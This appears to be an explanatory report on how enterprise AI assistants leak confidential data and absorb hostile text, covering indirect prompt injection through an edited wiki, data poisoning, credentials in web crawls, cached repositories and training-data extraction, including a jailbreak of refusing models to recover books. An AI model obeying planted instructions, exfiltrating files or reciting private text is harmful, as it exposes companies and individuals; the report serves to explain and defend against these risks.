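# Indirect prompt injection and poisoned training or web data in enterprise assistants

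## What an enterprise assistant learns from and what it reads

An enterprise assistant is a language model that answers requests from employees or customers and is connected to an organisation's email, files, chats and often the web. Microsoft describes one such assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, as connecting large language models to office programs and to the emails, chats and documents that the user has permission to open. An employee can ask what the company agreed with a supplier last spring, and the assistant searches the mail and writes an answer.

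An enterprise assistant takes in a great deal of text that nobody at the company wrote or checked, and much that the company would not want an outsider to see. That text can end up in the model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets; in a search index or cache, which is a stored copy that the assistant searches; or in the context, which is all the text the model reads for one answer. Different people can write to each place, and removing text ranges from trivial to nearly impossible, depending on where it is.

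In an invented example, a pump manufacturer keeps a confidential price list with the discounts it gives its largest customers. On Tuesday morning, someone in sales accidentally posts the list on a public page of the company's website. A colleague notices and takes it down on Wednesday morning. A smaller customer, who pays full price, wants to read it.

### The weights

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. To write an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Training shows the model existing text and adjusts its weights so that the tokens that actually came next become more probable. Formally, training lowers the sum of −log p(next token | preceding text) over the whole training set.

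Developers train a model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses very large amounts of text and gives the model its grammar and most of its knowledge. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure in the form that European law prescribes, puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens. The sources include pages that crawlers collected between about March 2013 and May 2026. Fine-tuning is later training that shapes behaviour. It uses much the same arithmetic on a smaller set of data, such as worked examples of a good reply to a customer. A company can also fine-tune a model on its own documents, and so choose to put its confidential text into the weights.

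Only the developer can change the weights, but anyone with a website can contribute to the training data, and so can some users. OpenAI may train on what individuals type into products such as ChatGPT, depending on their settings and opt-outs. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists chats as a source when the user has allowed it or has sent feedback. Microsoft says it does not train its foundation models on Copilot prompts, responses or the company data that Copilot retrieves. An employee who pastes a company price list into a personal chatbot account is therefore more likely to have it used for training than one who asks Copilot about it.

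The list on the public page could enter a model's weights through a crawl, an automated copy of web pages taken at a given time. Both OpenAI and Anthropic name Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes such copies about once a month, among their training sources. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl ran from 7 to 20 August and holds 2.14 billion pages. If the crawler fetches an address once in the month, and the mistake is equally likely to fall on any day, the chance that it copies a page that was up for one day is about one in 31. That estimate applies only to addresses the crawler visits, but a new address can be among them. About a third of the August pages, 0.7 billion, came from addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before. Other crawlers could also copy the page.

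If the crawler copied the page on Tuesday, taking the page down on Wednesday doesn't remove the copy. Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, writes in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that the foundation cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, the foundation leaves the address out of later crawls and hides it in its public search tools. Skrenta was responding to an investigation by *The Atlantic*, which accused the foundation of misleading publishers. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, the investigation found that none of the archive's content files appears to have changed since 2016. The two sides disagree about what publishers were told, but they agree that the published files stay as they are, which is what matters to the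 pump company.

The company also can't easily find out whether a developer used the copy. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, evaluated 38 of the public training summaries. Most providers named Common Crawl without saying which version they had used, and none listed the specific websites they crawl.

A model may be unable to recite the list even if the list was in its training set. It can do so only if it has memorized the passage, meaning that its weights store the text in a way that gives it unusually high probability, and one page among billions may well not be memorized. A memorized passage lasts as long as the model, because training stops at some date (January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*) and ordinary use afterwards doesn't change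 the weights. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* schedules Claude Opus 4.5, whose identifier carries the date 1 November 2025, to leave service on 22 January 2027, a little under fifteen months later. The weights will be kept even then, because Anthropic has committed to preserving them long term.

Removing the price list from a trained model is hard because the weights have no entry for it that an engineer could find and delete. The developer can train a new model without the page, which is thorough but very expensive. It can also fine-tune the model to decline questions about the price list, or screen its answers, but these measures hide the text without reliably removing it. A site owner's instructions to crawlers, in a file called robots.txt, affect only future collection. Anthropic says that blocking the training crawler signals that a site's "future materials" should stay out of training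 sets.

### The index

A model's weights go out of date, and an off-the-shelf model wasn't trained on a company's private files. Assistants therefore use retrieval, which means searching an index and adding the passages they find to the model's input. Engineers call the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and it requires no further training.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, set out the usual sequence. A second, smaller model, the embedding model, turns the user's question into a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for its meaning. The same model has already turned every document in the collection into a vector. The system scores each document by the angle between the two,

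sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

and passes the few highest scorers (five, in their experiments) to the language model. This is why a search for praise of a vendor's work can find an email that contains only the word "amazed". Copilot's index combines vectors of this kind with ordinary keyword search.

An enterprise assistant may draw on two indexes, one of the company's own content and one of the web. Employees fill the company index, mostly by saving files, but outsiders also get text into such collections. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) lists product reviews, support tickets and indexed web pages among the legitimate channels for this. Anyone who can publish a web page can add text to the web index.

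Text stays in an index until someone changes the source and the index is updated. For Copilot, Microsoft indexes new files on shared sites daily and changes to already indexed files immediately. An administrator can also exclude a whole site, such as the one that holds payroll. The price list may be in an organisation-wide index, but Copilot returns it only to users who have permission to open the file. A model's weights have no such permission check, so anything the model has memorized is available to everyone who uses it.

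This protection doesn't cover the copy on the public page. AI companies run separate crawlers for different purposes; OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training material and OAI-SearchBot for its search features. If the search crawler stored the page on Tuesday and the page was then taken down, the smaller customer's assistant might still find the prices on Thursday. This exposure ends when the crawler returns or the company gets the entry withdrawn. OpenAI estimates that its search system takes about 24 hours to adjust to changes in robots.txt. But if a site has allowed both crawlers, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so the price list could disappear from the search index within days but stay in a training set for years.

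### The context

The context holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any retrieved material. In Copilot, the request goes first to an intermediate layer, which searches the company's data, adds what it finds to the prompt and sends the prompt to the model. The model's reply passes back through the same layer before the user sees it.

The operator, the user and whoever wrote each retrieved passage all add text to the context. Some of those passages come straight from the live web. When a ChatGPT user asks a question, the system may fetch a page under a third name, ChatGPT-User, and OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to these visits because a person started them. Anthropic also has a separate agent for fetching pages on a user's behalf, but lets site owners block it through robots.txt.

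Text stays in the context for one answer, or for one conversation if the software resends earlier turns with each new request. After that, the model retains nothing from it, though copies can remain in chat histories and logs.

While the page's text is in its context, though, the model has the exact wording. If the smaller customer asked an assistant about pump prices on Tuesday afternoon and the assistant opened the page, it could quote every discount correctly. A new visit on Thursday would find nothing, but Tuesday's answer would still be in the customer's chat history, which the pump company can't delete.

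### An outsider edits a page

Different text can arrive by the same route. The pump company's own assistant often consults a trade wiki on maintenance that anyone can edit. A seller of inferior seals adds a few lines praising its seals and instructing any AI assistant that reads the page to recommend them and leave out the alternatives.

Once these lines are in the model's context, they can take effect immediately. The underlying weakness, according to Ahmed and colleagues, is that the model receives the operator's instructions, the retrieved documents and the user's message as a single stream of tokens, and nothing at run time firmly separates instructions from material to be read. Developers train models to ignore lines like the seller's, and a model may well do so, but nothing in the design guarantees it. Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for this technique, in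 which someone other than the assistant's user or operator hides instructions in content the assistant reads.

Every engineer whose question retrieves the wiki page also gets the seller's lines, until somebody corrects the page and the index is updated. Getting malicious text retrieved can be hard. On 11 standard document collections, Chang and colleagues found that ordinary queries never retrieved malicious text that its author hadn't tuned for retrieval, though they also showed that an attacker can do this tuning cheaply. The seal seller has an easier task than the attacker in that test, who had to get a new document retrieved, because the wiki page already ranks well for questions about seals and a few added lines probably won't change that.

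Hostile text can also reach a model's weights through its training data. If a crawler copies the wiki before an editor repairs it, the seller's lines stay in the archived copy after the repair. Planting or altering data that a model will train on or retrieve, in order to change its behaviour, is called data poisoning. Some hostile text is already in the archives. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 files that site owners had written specifically for language models, all from its July 2026 crawl, and found prompt injections in a few. An injected sentence can act as an order when it is in the model's context, but in a training set it is one more example of text to predict among trillions of tokens, and a single copy would normally have very little effect.

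### Two failures, and where they meet

The price list and the wiki edit are different failures. With the price list, the assistant takes in confidential text and reveals it to the wrong reader. A careless upload, a routine crawl and a customer's honest question are enough to cause this, without any attacker. The wiki edit is hostile text that changes the assistant's behaviour, and it can make the assistant recommend bad seals without leaking anything. A company can prevent the leak by keeping confidential text out of the assistant or by checking who is asking. These measures do little against hostile text. For that, the company needs to control who can write to the sources the assistant reads, or what the assistant may do after reading them.

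The two failures can combine when one context holds both planted and private text and the assistant can send messages out. Suppose the added lines on the wiki tell the assistant to look up the current price list and include it in an email to the seller. When an engineer asks an innocent question about seals, the assistant retrieves the wiki page, follows the added instructions and searches the company's files. The permission check passes because it tests only whether the engineer may read the list, not who wrote the request for it. The result is exfiltration, the movement of data out of an organisation to someone not entitled to it. The two failures can also combine in training, if planted text makes a model more likely to repeat private text it learned elsewhere.

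Telling the seller's lines from the engineer's question requires provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, when it was taken, who controlled it and how it was changed. An index can store this record beside every passage. In the context, software can label each passage with its source, though the model processes the label as ordinary text. The weights keep no such record. Provenance filtering means admitting, weighting or rejecting data by this record rather than by its content. A filter that trusts the wiki as a whole admits the seller's edit unless the record covers individual edits. The price list is even harder to catch because it came unaltered from the manufacturer's own website, a legitimate source.

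## How confidential material gets into crawls, caches and training sets

A colleague noticed the pump manufacturer's price list because anyone who opened it could see what it was. Much of the confidential text on the public web is harder to spot because it is in the code behind web pages, which people don't normally read.

### Passwords in public pages

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to an online service to prove it has permission to use the service. Anyone who copies the key can usually use the service too. A web developer who wants a sign-up form to add names to a mailing list can keep the mailing service's key on the company's server, where visitors never see it, or paste it into the page's code. The form works either way, and pasting is quicker, but every browser or crawler that visits the page then downloads the key along with the code.

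Truffle Security, which makes a scanner for leaked credentials, measured how often this happens by scanning Common Crawl's December 2024 archive, which holds 2.67 billion pages in about 400 terabytes (Leon, 2025, *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*). Twenty servers split the archive's 90,000 files into separate records and ran the scanner over them. The scanner tried each string that looked like a credential on the service it belonged to, and Truffle counted only the credentials that the service accepted.

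The scan found 11,908 working credentials on 2.76 million pages, about one in every thousand pages scanned. The most common were keys to Mailchimp, an email marketing service, with nearly 1,500. On one page, the developers had written 17 working addresses for posting messages into Slack channels into the code of a customer chat box.

On those figures, the average credential appeared on about 230 pages, though a few extreme cases raise the average. Truffle found 63% of the credentials on more than one page, and one key to a service called WalkScore appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Some software firms put the same key into every client's website, and Leon points out that anyone can use such a key to identify the clients. A model is also more likely to memorize a string that is repeated in its training data.

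The count of 11,908 is a minimum for the archive because it excludes strings the scanner couldn't verify, which Leon says are far more numerous. The leaks also vary in seriousness. A thief can use a Mailchimp key to steal data or send fraudulent email in a company's name, while a stolen key to WalkScore, which rates how walkable a neighbourhood is, probably does little harm.

Leon also claims more in the title than the scan showed. Truffle searched a public archive that DeepSeek and other developers draw on. It had no access to DeepSeek's actual training set, and developers usually filter a crawl before they train on it. Truffle also didn't try to get any model to recite a key. It was worried instead that models trained on millions of examples of keys pasted into code may advise programmers to do the same. Expired keys contribute to that risk as much as working ones.

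Truffle then had to warn people, but writing to some 12,000 website owners, many of whom wouldn't know what an API key was, would have looked like spam. The company went to the services whose users had leaked the most keys, and together they cancelled several thousand. The cancelled keys are still in the December 2024 archive, but they no longer work. The pump manufacturer can't do the same with its price list.

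### Files that were public for a while

In August 2024, Lasso, another security company, investigated a LinkedIn post claiming that OpenAI was training on private repositories, the folders in which programmers keep their code on the site GitHub. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) recounts that the repository in question had once been public and that Microsoft's search engine Bing still listed its pages. ChatGPT, which used Bing for its searches, had picked up the repository's name and generated plausible but invented contents for it, so its answers did not suggest that OpenAI had trained on the repository.

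Lasso then searched Bing for its own repositories and found one that it had briefly made public by mistake. ChatGPT could confirm only that the repository existed, but Microsoft's Copilot returned actual contents from it. Bing had stored a copy of the pages while they were public, and Copilot could apparently read that copy.

To find out how many organisations had the same problem, Lasso used a public log of GitHub activity to list every organisation-owned repository that had been public at any time in 2024. It picked out those that now gave a "not found" error, which GitHub shows for both deleted and private repositories, and searched Bing for stored copies. Lasso recovered pages from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including Google, IBM, PayPal and Microsoft itself. The pages contained more than 300 private keys and tokens and the names of over 100 internal software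 packages. An attacker can publish a malicious package under one of these names, which the company's systems may then download.

The figure of 20,580 counts what Lasso recovered from Bing's cache, and Lasso describes only a few tests through Copilot. Copilot could plausibly have returned much of the rest, since it read from the same cache, but Lasso didn't check each one. The figure presumably includes both code exposed by accident and code that owners published on purpose and later withdrew.

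Microsoft rated the problem as low in severity and told Lasso that the caching was acceptable. That position has some merit, because the pages were public when Bing copied them, anyone else could have copied them, and search engines had kept such caches for years. But finding an old cached page used to take some skill and a reason to look, whereas Copilot would fetch the contents for anyone who asked about them.

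Despite the low rating, Microsoft removed the links to cached pages from Bing and closed the site that served them. Lasso's post says this took two weeks, but a press release by Lasso (2025) puts the warning in November 2024 and the change in January 2025, which would make it at least a month. The change stopped people from reaching the cached pages, but Copilot still had access. Microsoft was taking legal action against the makers of a tool for bypassing the safety measures on its AI products, and the tool's repository was no longer on GitHub. On 14 January 2025, after the fix, Lasso asked Copilot for the tool's code, and Copilot supplied it.

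Lasso reports no later test, and it is still unclear whether Microsoft ever deleted the stored pages or how long Copilot kept reading them. Lasso advised the affected organisations to replace any exposed keys, which is sound advice whether or not Microsoft deleted the pages.

### Personal data in scraped collections

Crawlers also collect personal documents that people put online for other purposes. CommonPool, released in 2023 for training image models, contains 12.8 billion captioned images that researchers gathered from Common Crawl's archives. Rachel Hong, Jevan Hutson, William Agnew and colleagues examined about 0.1% of it for *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) and found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates, along with résumés that they could match to real people. If that sample was representative, the whole collection contains about a thousand times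 as many such documents.

CommonPool's makers tried to protect privacy by using software to blur faces, but it missed many of them. Blurring the face on a passport also leaves the name and number readable.

CommonPool consists of captions and links to images, which users download from the original sites. If someone removes a scanned passport from a website, people who download the collection later won't get it. This is an advantage over Common Crawl's fixed archive files, but removing the image doesn't delete copies that earlier users have already made.

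### Chats and documents that users hand over

Developers can also collect text from services they already run, without taking it from the public web. An early scandal involved Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman that the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched in December 2020. Scatter Lab also ran apps that analysed people's relationships from the private messages they uploaded. It trained Iruda on those messages, about 9.4 billion from some 600,000 users, without removing names, phone numbers or addresses.

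Scatter Lab's chatbot Iruda could leak users' messages without memorizing them, because it picked its replies from a database of about 100 million sentences that real users had written. A stranger's words could come out exactly as typed. Scatter Lab withdrew it within weeks, and in April 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company about 103 million won (some $93,000 at the time). The company argued that its users had agreed to a privacy policy that mentioned developing new services. The other people in those users' conversations hadn't agreed to anything. The regulator held that people who upload messages to learn about their love lives don't, by doing so, agree to have them used in a chatbot.

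AI companies now state their terms more explicitly, and the terms differ between consumers and businesses. In June 2026 Google emailed customers to say that it uses their saved history and media to improve its services, including by training generative models. Parker (2026), in *Google AI Leaks Dev's Content Plans Hidden Inside Google Docs*, notes that the setting is on unless the user turns it off. For Workspace, which includes Docs and Drive, Google promises not to use content without permission to train models that serve other products.

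OpenAI and Anthropic also treat business data differently from consumers' chats. In March 2023, OpenAI stopped training by default on data that businesses send through its API. When Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025 to allow training on chats, it excluded commercial customers from the change. Microsoft's promise not to train on Copilot data is a similar business term.

Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), which summarises a report by Tom Howarth in *Science*, points out that a contract can rule out training on a user's text and still allow other uses. Separate clauses may cover how long the company keeps the text, when its staff may review it, and whether it may analyse the text after removing names.

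Reading a document to answer a question isn't training, although the two can look alike to a user. In 2024 a user named Bankston complained that Google's Gemini had summarised a private file without permission. Digital Trends reported Google's reply that Gemini can summarise an open document if the user has enabled the feature, and that it saves neither the document nor the summary. If that is right, the text was in the model's context only for that one answer.

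### The character in a private Google Doc

In August 2026 the solo developer of *Operation Octo*, a small video game, accused Google's AI search of revealing a secret character. A player had been asking the AI about the game for fun, and some of the answers seemed oddly well informed to the developer, who suggested asking about future content. The AI produced "Vantage Tripod", the exact name of a planned character. According to TechSpot's *Google's AI somehow knew a game secret* (2026), the developer had told nobody the name and hadn't put it in the game's code or files. As far as the developer knew, the only digital copy of the name was in a private Google Doc.

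Google replied that it doesn't scan private Workspace content to train its foundational models. Its statement, given in full in Android Authority's *Google's AI Search seemingly leaked unreleased game content* (2026), also says that Google may index a document that is open to anyone with the link if somebody posts the link where a crawler can find it. That is one possible explanation, but nobody has shown that it happened here. Parker suspects the June change to Google's consumer terms, but that notice concerned saved history and media, and Google repeated its promise about Docs in response to this case.

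TechRadar's *Is Google Gemini trained on Google docs?* reports that the AI also described game mechanics that the developer had written down only the day before. That makes training an unlikely source, since a company doesn't train and release a new model overnight. If the details came from the document, they came through a live connection to it, such as an index. Google has an optional feature that lets its AI search draw on a user's own files. But as eWeek's *Did Google AI Leak Unreleased Game Content From a Private Doc?* (2026) observes, it personalises that user's answers, and the player was reportedly using a private browsing window. For the player to see the developer's file, Google's permission checks would have had to fail badly.

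The AI may simply have guessed. Fans already knew that the game would have a "Tripod Fish", which leaves one word to find. The AI also got some things wrong. When asked for its source, it answered that it had made the name up, though this is poor evidence, because a language model has no dependable record of where its words come from. TechRadar adds that nobody would have noticed the wrong guesses. If a model has a chance p of hitting on a secret name each time someone asks, the chance of at least one hit in N attempts is

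1 − (1 − p)^N.

If we assume for illustration that p is one in a thousand, and there are 500 curious players across any number of games, the chance of at least one correct guess is 39%. We would hear only from the astonished developer whose secret came up, because the others would have nothing to report. A guess is a less likely explanation for the new mechanics, unless the AI described them vaguely enough to fit many games of the type.

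### What would settle such a case

The possible explanations lead to different results if someone asks the same question again under controlled conditions, and each would leave a different record.

| Explanation | What repeated questions would bring | The record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model trained on the text | The detail returns from any account with search switched off, but never from a model whose training ended before the text existed | The passage in the training data |
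| The assistant opened the private file | The detail appears only for accounts connected to the file | The assistant's retrieval log and the file's access log |
| A search index holds a copy | The detail appears for anyone while search is on, and stops when it is off | The stored copy, or a citation to it |
| The model guessed | The answers vary and most are wrong, and the model invents equally plausible details about other games | A large set of answers, with the misses included |

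A failed test doesn't rule out training, because a model that has memorized a passage may recite it only when the question is worded in a certain way. The tests also become unreliable once the information is public. The player couldn't get the *Operation Octo* answer a second time, and after the developer posted about it on Reddit, the AI gave the name and cited the post. eWeek advises saving the full prompt, response, citations and access logs after an incident like this. Those affected can save the conversation and check their sharing settings, but only the AI company can search the training data and retrieval logs.

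To detect leaks, an organisation can put a long random string in a sensitive document in advance. No model will guess the string, so if it appears in an answer, it must have come from a copy of the document. This method works for exact wording but can't detect ideas that someone has taken from the document and reworded.

### Two disputes over unpublished research

Scientists and AI companies had two disputes over ideas in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic announced that its AI agents had found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses, part of an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing system CRISPR. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had worked on such systems for years with a team at the University of Copenhagen, recognised the pattern. His team had shared unpublished drafts with Claude, and he called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". According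 to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic answered that it hadn't trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them, according to an article that The Irish Times reprinted from *The New York Times* in 2026 under the title *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* Taken literally, the first claim seems to conflict with Anthropic's summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5, which lists chats from users who allow it. Both can be true if Anthropic meant the model that ran this search, or the Copenhagen team's chats in particular. It would help to know which kind of account the team used and whether its settings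 allowed training on its chats.

Coincidence is a more plausible explanation here than it was for the game. Anthropic's agents were searching DNA databases, and two groups that search similar data for similar systems can easily find the same one. The agents' logs should show whether they reached the result by working from the sequences or started with a suspiciously good idea of where to look.

The other dispute concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are the subject of a million-dollar prize. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the equations can break down in finite time. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the problem privately. They had used several AI tools, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Buckmaster said they had put all their drafts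 into Codex throughout the project. He asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. According to Buckmaster, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, OpenAI told him that the model didn't look up user data, but didn't answer when he asked again about training.

OpenAI agrees that news of the pair's progress prompted its work. It says it began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the great prize problems. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), it then put roughly 10,000 agents on the remaining problems at a cost of millions of dollars. So some information did reach OpenAI through gossip, which no rule about training data would have prevented. Knowing that a famous problem has just been solved is very useful to anyone deciding where to spend that kind of money.

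OpenAI's position on the drafts changed. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI said in September that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication and that nobody had accessed specific user data. It added that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped. By October, according to Research POP, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the pair's recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the result. The later statement is much stronger, but it relies on OpenAI's own investigation and covers "recent" activity, while the drafts had been going into Codex for the whole project.

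The September wording shows why de-identification does little to protect this kind of material. Removing names and account details from a chat protects the person who wrote it, but a proof strategy or a list of discounts is just as useful without its author's name.

Another mathematician, Thom, had a similar exchange with OpenAI earlier. He and a colleague had spent months discussing a problem with ChatGPT before an OpenAI system produced a proof. He asked whether those chats had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked. Sellke, an OpenAI researcher, replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom now argues that the reply dealt only with direct access and calls it dishonest in hindsight.

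Neither Mestre nor Buckmaster claims to have proof that a company used his work, and an outsider would struggle to obtain any. A model trained on a draft might learn the approach without being able to reproduce the wording, in which case tests for leaked wording would find nothing. A dated record of each model's training data, open to an independent auditor, would be better evidence because it could show whether the drafts were included.

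Even that record wouldn't cover every route. Howarth's report in *Science* raises the possibility that a company could analyse many conversations together to learn, for example, which problems are attracting attention and which look close to a breakthrough. In a field with a handful of specialists, a few people asking about the same obscure problem would stand out even with their names removed. Howarth presents this as a risk and doesn't suggest that it explains either dispute. Researchers with especially sensitive work can avoid this risk by running an open-weight model on their own machines, if they have the equipment and can do without some features of a hosted service.

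## How a trained model repeats text it has seen

Suppose a crawler copied the pump manufacturer's price list and a developer trained a model on the copy. Whether the smaller customer can then extract the list from the model depends on how much probability the model assigns to the list's exact words.

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorization, in which the weights store a text, from extraction, in which the model outputs the stored text. A model can memorize a passage that nobody manages to extract.

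### The test and the number of tries

The usual test is to give the model the first 50 tokens (about 37 English words) of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it continues with the other 50 exactly. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) formally define a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain some k-token string c followed directly by s, and the model, given c, produces s when the software picks the most probable token at every step.

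This gives only a yes or a no. Chat assistants usually pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can bring different answers and a user can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore calculate the probability p of the whole continuation. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

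p = P(z₁ | c) × P(z₂ | c, z₁) × … × P(z₅₀ | c, z₁, …, z₄₉).

Because p is the product of 50 token probabilities, a small drop in each one lowers p sharply. If every token has probability 0.99, p is about 0.6, but at 0.87 it is about 0.001.

By the same formula as for guesses at the game character's name, seeing the continuation at least once with chance q takes

n = log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

tries. For p = 0.001 and q = 0.5, that is log 0.5 / log 0.999, or about 693. Raising q to 0.95 takes about 3,000. A script can send that many requests cheaply unless the service limits them. Someone after a password can also try each answer on the login page and keep the one that works. The pump customer has no such check, and would be left with 693 price lists, nearly all of them invented.

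The yes-or-no test can miss passages that a model produces quite often. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model Llama 1 13B continues a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly with probability 0.1431, about one time in seven. The test records a failure because picking the most probable token at every step leads to slightly different wording. If that version and one other near miss are also counted, the model produces the passage almost word for word at least 36% of the time.

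### What makes a model memorize a passage

Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of models with a public training set. The models were more likely to reproduce passages that occurred more often in the training set, and larger models reproduced more passages. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share reproduced by 19 percentage points, on a sample that the researchers had weighted towards repeated text. Models also reproduced more when given longer prompts. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

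When a trained model reproduces a passage, it is hard to tell whether the cause is repetition in the training data or that the passage was easy to predict. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated the two causes experimentally in *Hubble*. They trained pairs of models on the same text, but added biographies, book passages and test questions to the training data of one model in each pair. They randomly chose which items to add and whether they appeared 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

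More copies and a larger model both increased memorization. A larger training set reduced it, because the same number of copies made up a smaller share of the text. When the smaller training set contained 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model could identify almost any missing detail if the researchers supplied the rest. It did much worse when they gave it only the person's name.

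Memorization also depended on when the added text appeared during training. The final model hadn't memorized text that appeared only in the first quarter. It memorized more when the text appeared only in the last quarter than when the copies were spread over the whole run.

OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra, a current commercial model, on more than 10 trillion tokens, which is at least 20 times the size of Hubble's training set. The larger set dilutes a single page further, but a larger model memorizes more, and the Hubble results don't show which effect is stronger at that scale.

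### From GPT-2 to whole books

The early attacks collected whatever text a model produced. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 200,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-2 and inspected the ones the model assigned the highest probability. They found the full text of a common software licence and some people's email addresses, most of which had probably occurred many times in the training data. They also found repetitive strings that had high probability but were not memorized.

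Chatbots seemed safer because developers train them to converse rather than continue a text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues bypassed this training by asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually produced other text, some of it from its training data. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), training data appeared 150 times as often as in normal use. The researchers collected more than 10,000 distinct passages for $200. In *Retracing the Past* (2025), Ko, Billa and colleagues reached extraction rates of up to 22.2% on an open Llama model without knowing what was in its training data.

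In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe trying to recover 13 specific books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They mostly chose books that another open Llama model was known to have memorized heavily, and 11 of the 13 were in copyright in the United States.

The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, typically a sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safety measures. They sent randomly altered versions of the request, up to 10,000 of them, until one worked. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from it. They then counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words.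 These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% doesn't show how much of the book it had memorized. Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*.

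Most attempts on books in copyright recovered 10% or less. The method failed on all four models for *The Duchess War* and for a novel included as a control, which was published in July 2025, after the models' training had ended. The researchers warned the four companies that September, and three months later the method still worked on some of the systems. These results are for models from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

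### The case that the threat is overrated

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that verbatim repetition of pretraining data is overrated as a privacy threat, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. Exact extraction normally needs repetition, but developers train on huge and varied collections and usually go over them only a few times. Much of the text, such as Harry Potter, is also public.

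They also object to how researchers spend their time. Of 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, nearly half dealt with leaks of training data and only 2% with leaks through assistants that read private files and act for their users.

Mireshghallah and Li make an exception for fine-tuning. Memorization is more likely there because the fine-tuning set is small, the model may go over it many times, and the model trains on it last. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents therefore takes a risk that their main argument doesn't cover.

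Carlini and colleagues found that the fairly small models they studied rarely memorized passages that appeared once, which supports the claim about rare text. In the Hubble results, however, a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on some of the tests in models trained on 100 billion tokens, though picking the right answer takes much less memorization than reciting a document.

### Comparison with text the model never saw

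An output can match the training data without any memorization. A chatbot told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data, and any good model can finish a common phrase. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that a match is evidence of memorization only if the model gives the text a higher probability than it gives to comparable text it cannot have seen.

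They turn this into a statistical test. The researcher collects N unseen passages of the same kind and length, and scores each by the probability that the model gives it. For a passage under suspicion, the researcher then calculates

(1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If the result is below a false-positive rate chosen in advance, say 1%, the researcher may claim memorization. A result above that rate doesn't rule out memorization, since another prompt might have produced a lower one.

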